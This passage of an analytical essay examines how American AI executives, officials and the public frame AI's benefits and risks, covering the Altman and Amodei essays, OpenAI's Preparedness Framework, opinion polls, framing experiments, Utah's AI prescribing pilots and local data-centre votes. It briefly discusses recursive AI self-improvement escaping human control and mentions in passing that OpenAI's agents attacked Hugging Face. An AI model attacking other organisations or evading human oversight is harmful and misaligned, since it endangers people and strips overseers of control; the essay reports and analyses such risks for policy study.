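He calls the first "self-exemption". Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts longer lives and cures for most mental illness. Both men also make AI look like the next step in a history that nobody chose. Altman, for instance, describes history as moving from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the Intelligence Age, and leaves out the investors and executives who decided to pay for it. Both mention risks, but the risks don't change their forecasts. Finally, they describe a future that people could reach only with companies like theirs, while saying almost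 nothing about revenue, investors or competitors.

Barkett concludes that the two leaders write alike because of their companies' position. Few outsiders understand the most advanced models, so the people who build them gain the authority to say what the models mean for everyone else. Unlike a democratic government that promotes a technology, a company does not have to answer to voters. Barkett wants public forums in which AI companies have to argue openly as businesses with their own interests.

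Barkett's reading of Altman is convincing, but he is too hard on Amodei. Barkett judges a concession by whether it narrows the claims that follow. Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about biology, and less confident still about politics, where he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely". Barkett treats "eternal 1991", Amodei's name for a lasting democratic victory, as a prediction, but Amodei offers it as what might happen if a very difficult plan worked.

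Two essays are also too few to show that the resemblance came from a company's position rather than from imitation or a shared need for investors. Barkett acknowledges this and suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as well. He says he has no evidence about whether readers believed either man.

### When the builders warn of extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers signed it. In the 1950s, by contrast, nuclear companies played down the chance of a major accident.

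One can read the statement as a break with the American pattern of describing technology's risks as manageable. No risk is larger than extinction, no insurer could cover it, and nobody would be left to compensate. The signatories asked governments and others to reduce the risk, without naming a remedy or saying that anyone knew of one.

The statement can also be read as a version of containment in which a company takes the state's place. An AI company can present itself as the responsible builder of a dangerous technology, much as the state in *Containing the Atom* was the responsible regulator of one. In July 2025 Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that if OpenAI did not move quickly, somebody else would, and AI could end up with people who cared less about its effects on society (Fortune, 2025). On this argument, the more dangerous AI is, the more it matters that a careful company builds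 it first. Amodei's description of the risks as "the only thing standing between us" and a good future also fits this reading, because it treats the good future as the normal course of events and the risks as an obstacle to remove.

A company that both promotes a technology and polices it has the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress broke up in 1974 partly for that reason. Its successor as regulator, the NRC, did not have this conflict.

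Whether a company gives up control would be better evidence for choosing between the two readings than its executives' speeches or sincerity. If its leaders think the danger may be unmanageable, they should say in advance what finding would make them stop, let somebody outside the company judge whether it has occurred, and support laws that could stop them. If they see themselves as the responsible managers, they will accept scrutiny but try to keep the decision about whether to stop. Executives would give the same speeches under either reading, and they could be sincere under either, since a person who truly fears a technology may also truly believe that he is the right one to build it.

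The record so far favours the second reading, though not completely. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Keeping that promise would mean giving up the manager's job, but OpenAI decides when the promise applies. In May 2023 Altman urged senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before a release would be disastrous. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which binds Anthropic but lets each company write its own safety framework.

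Altman has also talked more about smaller or less deliberate harms. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he worried that a small fault in a model's aims could do great damage when hundreds of millions of people use it (summarised in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). That October he said he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Such harms seem easier to manage, because a company can notice them and change the model.

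In March 2026, he forecast that the thinking capacity inside data centres could exceed all human capacity outside them by late 2028 (Fortune, 2026). He also expected presidents and chief executives to become unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. These forecasts made the manager's position look weaker, because a company's leaders would depend on the technology they were supposed to control.

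In 2026, Amodei returned to the dangers at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Amodei's title suggests that the risks are manageable, since adolescence is a dangerous age that most people survive.

### Turning a danger into a threshold

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how such a policy turns an open-ended fear into something staff can act on.

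OpenAI defines the severe harm it is trying to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It names three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. For each, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open new ones. Staff test the model, an internal group advises on the results, and the company's leaders decide what to do, while a board committee oversees them.

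Self-improvement is the clearest example. The fear is that each AI will design a better one until people can no longer follow or stop the process. Nobody can measure that directly, so one test OpenAI uses is whether AI has cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and kept it there for several months. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, the threshold would be four weeks. OpenAI would classify a model that reached the threshold as Critical, and says it would halt further development until it had worked out adequate protections.

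This improves on a warning about extinction because employees know what to look for, and an outsider with access to the figures could check whether the company had kept its word. But the question is now whether a model has crossed a threshold, rather than how bad things could get. The definition of severe harm has a minimum but no maximum, so an attack that killed 5,000 people would fall into the same class as one that killed everybody. A company may also set a threshold in the wrong place, or its staff may notice too late that a model has passed it.

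By the four checks, the framework leaves the risk without an upper limit but treats a remedy as enough once the company's leaders are satisfied with it. It does not say who would pay if those leaders were wrong. It also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Even so, if OpenAI stopped at the Critical threshold with a competitor close behind, that would be some of the strongest evidence yet that a company saw the danger as more than a management problem.

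### Is AI coming anyway?

Altman's argument for moving quickly depends on the belief that somebody will build advanced AI whatever OpenAI does. Oldenburg and Papyshev object to this kind of determinism, which they find among both the industry's critics and its supporters. They read Andreessen, MIRI and DAIR as all treating the future as largely settled. Andreessen expects technology and free markets to bring prosperity as long as governments do not interfere. MIRI expects extinction and DAIR expects deeper inequality, unless people act as each recommends. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such stories leave policymakers with a choice between extremes.

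They make a similar complaint about thresholds in public policy. Biden's order treated the amount of computing used to train a model as a sign of danger, which they say reduces government to "technical containment". The amount of computing doesn't predict harm that comes from where people use a model or from its unexpected behaviour after release. They think the European Union's fixed risk categories have the same weakness.

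Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer regulators to start from harm that has already happened. Officials would keep records of incidents, try out rules on a small scale, invite the public to judge the results, and revise the rules. They would also make it easier for victims to complain and obtain compensation, which few people harmed by AI now receive. This proposal addresses who bears the loss more helpfully than anything in the two executives' essays.

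One objection is that nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, and that nuclear regulators improved their rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds, which is fair, because those accidents were survivable and MIRI's central claim is that humanity would not survive the AI accident that matters most.

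"Determinism" is also too harsh a word for some of these views. An engineer who says a bridge will collapse unless the city closes it does not think the collapse is inevitable. MIRI wants governments to halt development, and DAIR wants people to be free to refuse a technology, so both believe people could choose otherwise. The word fits better when an executive cites AI's inevitability as a reason to build it, since his company's work helps make it hard to avoid.

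### What insiders say in interviews

Richter (2026) argues in *Negotiating the future of AI* that the vagueness of the term "AI" helps interested groups steer public attention to their advantage. Vanessa Richter, Christian Katzenbach and Jing Zeng also interviewed 40 people who work on or around AI in the United States, Germany and China to find out which futures they were promoting.

The Americans disagreed about how to describe AI. Government and industry mostly described a race for global dominance. Technology companies also called AI the key to the future and presented themselves as the right people to regulate it, although some interviewees doubted that the companies' ethics departments had much power. Academics, campaigners, journalists and some industry researchers preferred to call AI a tool. One compared it to a hammer, which does nothing until a person picks it up.

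Several employees also said that their organisations used the term "AI" in announcements because it attracted attention and money, while colleagues talked among themselves about particular models and what those could do. The grand picture of AI may therefore be mainly a performance for outsiders. It still matters, because public performance is part of Jasanoff's definition of an imaginary.

In Germany, officials and campaigners hoped that well-regulated AI would keep the country and Europe independent of the United States and China. Industry wanted looser rules and more cooperation across borders. A third group, which included academics, insisted that AI should be a tool under human control, much as a similar group did in the United States. People in all three countries talked about a race and feared being left behind, so a sense of competition alone does not distinguish the American view.

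The boldest account of the benefits came from China, where interviewees from different sectors described AI as a trustworthy answer to problems such as crime, inequality and an ageing population. Some trusted the state to prevent misuse of their data, whereas American companies ask the public to trust the companies themselves. But the Chinese interviewees also worried about the shortage of advanced chips and complained that investors chased quick profits. The researchers could not interview Chinese journalists or campaigners, so the people most likely to question the official view may be missing.

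## 2019 to 2026: whether the pattern makes people accept AI

Executives and officials who promise great benefits and manageable risks usually want something from the public, such as business, votes or permission to build. Surveys and experiments can help test whether such promises make people accept AI. They show that Americans use AI widely but worry about it a great deal, and that encouraging messages do little to change their views on regulating it.

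### Approving, using and having no way to refuse

Whether Americans "accept" AI depends on whether accepting it means using it, approving of it, or putting up with it because they have no practical way to refuse. A job applicant who believes that AI will do the country more harm than good might still ask a chatbot to improve her cover letter, then send the letter to a company that ranks applicants with software she can't practically avoid.

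Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that researchers often use terms such as attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably. They define an attitude as an evaluation, ranging from optimism to scepticism, and acceptance as willingness to use AI. Neither definition covers the applicant's dealings with the company's software, which she didn't choose, but the broader term "tolerance for deployment" does. People tolerate deployment when they let a technology go into use, whether because they approve, are resigned to it or were given no say.

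Americans who use AI do not necessarily approve of it. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a 2025 YouGov survey in which 56 per cent of adults used AI tools and 28 per cent used them at least once a week. The interviewer Robert Wiblin discussed this with Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the polling organisation Pew Research Center. He described people who will use AI for daily chores but have "persistent overarching concerns" about its effect on society. Many people also want a way to refuse AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the public and AI experts both wanted more personal control over AI, although the experts were far more positive about it.

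Opinions also depend on what the AI is for. According to Biały and colleagues, people tend to favour AI that adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust it when it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. A single question about AI in general does not separate these cases.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, provides the most useful series of answers. Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It had asked nearly the same question five times before, though the 2021 version was longer and explained what AI was.

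| Date | More excited | More concerned | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 37% |

Concern jumped by 14 percentage points in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and has hardly moved since. Cautionary news increased at about the same time and may have contributed, but people were also trying chatbots. If the news were the main cause, one might expect three more years of it to have raised concern further. (Pew finished the latest survey before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.) But worry about jobs has kept growing. In 2026, 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and only 5 per cent expected more.

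People in other countries are more hopeful about AI. In a 47-country survey that KPMG and the University of Melbourne published in 2025, 69 per cent of people in China said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. Some Chinese respondents may have hesitated to criticise a technology their government promotes, but the gap is wide. If ordinary Americans believed in the American pattern more strongly than other people do, the American figure would probably be the higher one.

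They do not quite refute it, because asking whether benefits outweigh risks does not measure whether people think the risks can be fixed. *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts*, published by the medical research advocacy group Research!America, shows the difficulty most clearly. It asks people to choose between a statement that AI has tremendous potential to improve life and one that it brings significant risks, such as lost jobs or privacy. The share choosing the risks rose in every age group between 2020 and 2026. But someone who thought in the American pattern would agree with both statements and would want to add that the risks are under control.

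It is better to ask about benefits and risks separately. When Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) did so, 57 per cent rated the risks to society as high and 25 per cent rated the benefits as high. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, also used separate sets of questions because the two "need not be opposite ends of a single scale". Its four questions on risk cover unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. Even this more careful survey measures only how large people think these risks are, not whether they think anybody could prevent them.

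The older polls fit the pattern more closely. Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* (2019) reported that 41 per cent of adults supported developing AI, and said this left "a lot of other people opposing it". That was misleading, because only 22 per cent opposed it in the survey behind the article, by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. The rest took neither side or did not know. *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, based on a national survey in March 2020, found that most Americans supported developing AI, few wanted to ban it, and a majority favoured regulating it. A person with all three opinions welcomes the technology and expects law to deal with its dangers, which is roughly what the pattern predicts.

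### Making the benefits vivid

Jasanoff and Kim's work suggests several ways the pattern could lead people to tolerate a technology. Promoters might describe its benefits so vividly that people give less thought to the risks. People might leave the risks to experts. Losses might occur where few people notice them, or officials might dismiss objectors as irrational so that nobody has to answer them. Experimenters have most closely studied the effect of vividly described benefits.

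*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on 1,936 American adults from the same March 2020 survey. Everyone read a neutral definition of AI. One group then read that, according to some people, AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A second group read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences in random order, and a control group read neither. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the scoring of the question about a ban and averaged all three answers into a score from 0 (least support for AI) to 4 (most).

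Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Even the group that read only the frightening sentence, about the end of humanity, leaned slightly towards support on average. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was statistically significant, so neither sentence clearly changed opinion compared with reading nothing. That difference was small, with a standardised effect (Cohen's d) of 0.17. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55 times in 100.

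Participants also saw pictures of voice assistants, friendly robots or murderous film robots, or no picture. The pictures made no clear difference on their own, but they did in combination with the text. Support ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with Alexa and Siri to 2.22 among those who saw the frightening sentence with the Terminator and another film villain. These were the highest and lowest scores among 16 combinations, each seen by about 120 people, so the true gap is probably narrower.

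Bingaman and colleagues point out that a single sentence is a weak treatment, and they didn't test how long the effect lasted. Brewer, a co-author, later worked on a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, where people's use of technology news predicted changes in their support for AI. This suggests that repeated exposure matters, but people choose their own news, so the news may not be what changed their minds.

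Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave people more to read and found larger effects. They assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or, in the control group, nothing. Two texts explained how AI can save energy, for example in buildings, and two explained how much electricity it uses. In each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a journalist. The researchers registered their main predictions in advance.

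| Outcome | Change after the positive texts | Change after the negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | +20.5 points | −29.4 points |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2, not significant | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3, not robust |
| Belief that AI is good for humanity | +1.8, not significant | −10.5 |
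| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6, not significant | −9.3 |

The scale for the first two outcomes runs from −100 to 100, so people's beliefs about the environment moved a long way. Their views on regulation moved only about a fifth as much. The effect of the negative texts on regulation is also less certain than it looks. Brodeur and colleagues got a p-value of 0.027 from a one-sided test, which tests only for a change in the predicted direction. A one-sided test is legitimate when the prediction was made in advance, but a two-sided test would give 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

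Average support for stricter rules was about 42 on the scale without any text and about 37 after the positive texts, so people still clearly favoured regulating AI after reading praise for it. But the praise made them keener on subsidies and more inclined to choose a thermostat or fridge with AI. These results could be more useful to a company selling appliances than to one hoping to avoid regulation by Congress.

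The positive texts were about saving energy in buildings, which was also the purpose of the subsidy, while the negative ones covered AI more generally. This could explain why the positive texts changed opinions about subsidies most, while the negative ones also affected people's hopes for humanity. Online panellists who read one text and answered straight away may also respond differently from newspaper readers who see both arguments every week.

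*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* reports similar results from Germany, where 862 people read a news-style article about AI as a source of scientific information. Those whose article emphasised progress trusted AI modestly more than those whose article emphasised risk. This suggests that responding to talk of progress is not peculiarly American.

None of these experiments tests the American pattern as a whole. Bingaman and colleagues paired a great promise with a great danger but gave no remedy for the danger. A better experiment would describe the same benefit and danger to everyone, and tell a random half that a named safeguard had dealt with the danger. The researchers could then ask people whether they approve of the technology, would use it and would let a company install it nearby, and ask them again a month later.

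### Leaving the risks to experts

People might leave the risks of AI to experts, as patients who trust their surgeon do with the risks of anaesthesia. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) offers some evidence for this. In two preregistered experiments, messages about a consensus among scientists increased support for AI. But the experiments concerned socially good uses, which few people oppose, and scientists have no such consensus on many of the larger risks.

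Americans also view AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that this was mainly because people thought AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. Jasanoff and colleagues had complained that policymakers call harm "unintended" as though nobody had caused it, but these respondents seem to have held the scientists responsible. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that opinions of AI scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more common in daily life.

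Brodeur and colleagues found almost no difference between a message from a scientist and one from a journalist. The comparison is a poor test of trust in experts, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so participants who trusted scientists had a reason to believe both.

Americans seem to value independence more than expertise in those who oversee AI. Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how the technology develops and how people use it, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. The companies also ranked below government and international bodies. The White House accord of September 2026 nevertheless gives most of the work of controlling AI to the companies, with auditors to check them. If Americans judge a safeguard by who runs it, this arrangement will reassure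 fewer of them than its four layers might suggest.

### Hidden losses and dismissed objectors

Nobody has properly tested whether Jasanoff and Kim's claim that the public stops noticing losses the state underwrites holds for AI. Neither Bingaman and colleagues nor Brodeur and colleagues told participants who would pay if something went wrong. An experimenter could easily add that information and test whether support for a product falls when people learn that its maker has limited its liability.

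The polls suggest that many Americans already think about losses. Leodex reports that company liability for harm, privacy and child safety were among the issues people in Anthropic's survey most wanted the government to act on. The lawsuits against AI companies also keep particular victims in the news.

Dismissing objectors as irrational also has a long history, as when a judge complained that agencies might have to consider "scientifically ignorant" fears of a reactor. In an American poll, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that adults who knew more about current AI were more likely to support stronger regulation. The institute campaigns for such regulation and may have chosen its questions accordingly, but the result still makes it harder to dismiss the demand for rules as ignorance.

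Self-interest explains some of the opposition better. Axios noted in 2019 that women, people on low wages and people without a degree were less likely to support AI. They were also the least likely to help design it and the most likely to be harmed by it. A warehouse worker who expects to lose his job to a machine may be right to object even if he knows very little about how it works.

### Why Americans are wary

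The simplest explanation for American wariness of AI is that institutions, rather than the public, picture technology this way. Congress can limit a company's liability or pay for a laboratory without persuading the public that the technology is safe. On this view, public wariness is consistent with officials and executives holding the imaginary, but it weakens the idea that the imaginary persuades people. They may tolerate AI because it appears in their office software without anyone asking them.

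Some people may also believe that AI is manageable but distrust those who manage it. More than 70 per cent of those in Anthropic's survey wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI, including 79 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans. People seldom ask for rules that they think will be useless. But in the summary of his interview with Yam, Wiblin attributes the public's apprehension partly to a fear that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. Some Americans presumably want a regulator because they think it will work, and others because it is the only protection available. Pollsters could distinguish the two groups by asking what people expect a regulator to achieve.

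A third explanation, for which there is better evidence, is that people see the benefits and the danger of AI as coming from the same abilities. In a large survey by Anthropic (2026), 48 per cent of people ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, and 64 per cent feared that it would put people out of work. A machine capable of doing a medical researcher's work could also do an accountant's. Telling people how capable AI will become may therefore make them more afraid.

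Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, provide some support for this. In August 2026 they asked American adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. Ninety-one per cent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The staff's much higher expectations of AI did not lead them to see it as harmless to jobs.

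The public expects less of AI than the staff do, but its expectations are still high. The researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model to see what growth they implied for 2030. According to a summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026), the median was 5.4 per cent for the 10,980 adults surveyed from the public and 17.1 per cent for the 1,334 staff. The American economy usually grows by 2 or 3 per cent a year. These figures depend on Anthropic's model, and most people do not have a growth forecast in mind. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans are wary of AI because they are not convinced it will be powerful.

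### Utah lets an AI prescribe

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month and can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after the AI has made them, and after that checks a weekly sample.

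This is an unusually clear example of officials setting bounds on a risk. The list of treatments limits how much harm a mistake can do, and the stages limit how many mistakes can happen before a doctor notices. The stages catch common faults better than rare ones. A fault that harmed one patient in ten would almost certainly appear among the first 100. But if a fault harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that none of the first 500 would be harmed, and by then the doctors would be checking only a sample. That risk may be acceptable for a skin cream, but it would be harder to accept for a heart drug.

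The contract is more cautious than the idea of an AI doctor might suggest. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from the launch and states that the state does not endorse the technology. Anyone who suffers physical harm can still seek compensation under any law that the state hasn't waived. The patient therefore bears the loss first and must then recover it from the company, whereas most of the presidents' texts on AI don't specify who bears a loss.

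An earlier pilot in Utah met more resistance. In January the state allowed a system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) suggested that the model could "reshape access to care". Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then about 10 per cent of the rest, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

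The state's medical board, which oversees the licensing of doctors, had no part in the decision and complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the members strongly recommended suspending the programme. Officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They noted that 11 of the 14 members had signed the letter, thanked them for their dedication and said they deeply valued the board's clinical expertise.

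The objectors in this dispute were the experts, and officials answered them courteously. This doesn't fit the idea that officials win tolerance by deferring to experts and dismissing everyone else. The state relied instead on a procedure with a fixed number of checks at each stage, and it had agreed to that procedure before the board could comment.

The pilots also cannot show that bounding a risk makes people accept it. The Utah Department of Commerce says its AI programme is meant to remove regulatory barriers temporarily while it watches the results. Officials who wanted to permit new uses of AI designed the stages, so the stages may be a result of their willingness rather than its cause. The patients chose to sign up and can still see a doctor instead, perhaps at a higher price. Researchers could test whether the stages reassure anybody by describing the same service to two groups, mentioning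 the doctors' checks to only one of them, and comparing how many people enrol.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

Four weeks after the acne pilot's approval, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems and most other internet services. They voted against the industry on every measure except one in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois.

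Data centre developers can offer a town jobs, investment and property taxes. Voters told reporters that they worried about water, noise, the size of the sites and the strain on the electricity grid. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds energy bills and the loss of local control. Most of these are ordinary complaints about a large industrial neighbour, and people can have them without holding an opinion on superintelligence.

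The measures differed in how they treated the risk. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, so their voters thought no remedy would be enough. Four others, including Defiance and Sunbury, set a strict limit on the risk by banning only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, about as much electricity as 20,000 homes. A measure in Wisconsin requires voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million, so voters there will judge the risk case by case. Some of the Illinois votes were only advisory. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, therefore overstates the results in writing that voters in every place except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

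Mahoney is more helpful on who gains and who loses. He writes that data centres are more likely to be located in communities of colour, and that much of the national opposition grew out of a campaign by Black-led groups in Memphis against pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility. The groups wanted cleaner air, but also a say in whether companies could build such facilities at all. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time.

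In Texas the complaint was about public money. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the state's sales tax exemption for data centres is approaching a projected cost of $3.3 billion. Senator-elect James Talarico campaigned to end it. A community organiser in El Paso said that rural voters had noticed the same officials closing schools for lack of money and "giving billions to data centers". This resembles the privatised benefits and nationalised risks that Jasanoff and Kim described, except that the voters could see the cost. Jasanoff and Kim argued that the public overlooks such arrangements, but that may be true only until people notice the cost in their bills or in school closures.

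Objecting to data centres also helped people win office. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and defeated him. Such wins make it harder for politicians to dismiss objectors as irrational, since the objectors may be a majority. AI had not been a strongly partisan subject until then. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), published in July, described the issue as still not polarised, though it found partisan differences.

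Voters could use the ballot to refuse a data centre, but a job applicant has no similar way to refuse a company's software. The ballot gave voters less power over their electricity bills. If a town bans a data centre and the company builds it twenty miles away on the same grid, residents may still share the cost through their bills, without the town receiving the taxes. Many who voted for a ban probably also use services that data centres run, and they could consistently want to use a chatbot without wanting its computers in their county.

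The votes are strong evidence that promises of jobs and tax revenue did not settle local objections in these places. They are weaker evidence about the country as a whole. More than half of the measures came from citizens' petitions, so opponents had already organised there, and towns content with their data centres had no reason to hold a vote. A Bowling Green State University poll in October partly addresses this problem because it covered all of Ohio, and 71 per cent of people favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

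The votes also don't show that distrust of AI caused the defeats. People who feared for their jobs, wanted cheaper electricity or were angry about tax breaks all voted the same way. No town voted on the same project twice, once with a binding promise to protect household bills and once without. A state regulator could approximate that comparison by requiring the promise in some districts before others. If opposition fell where companies had to pay for the extra power, the objection would have been mainly to the cost, whereas if it stayed the same, people would have been objecting to something other than their bills.
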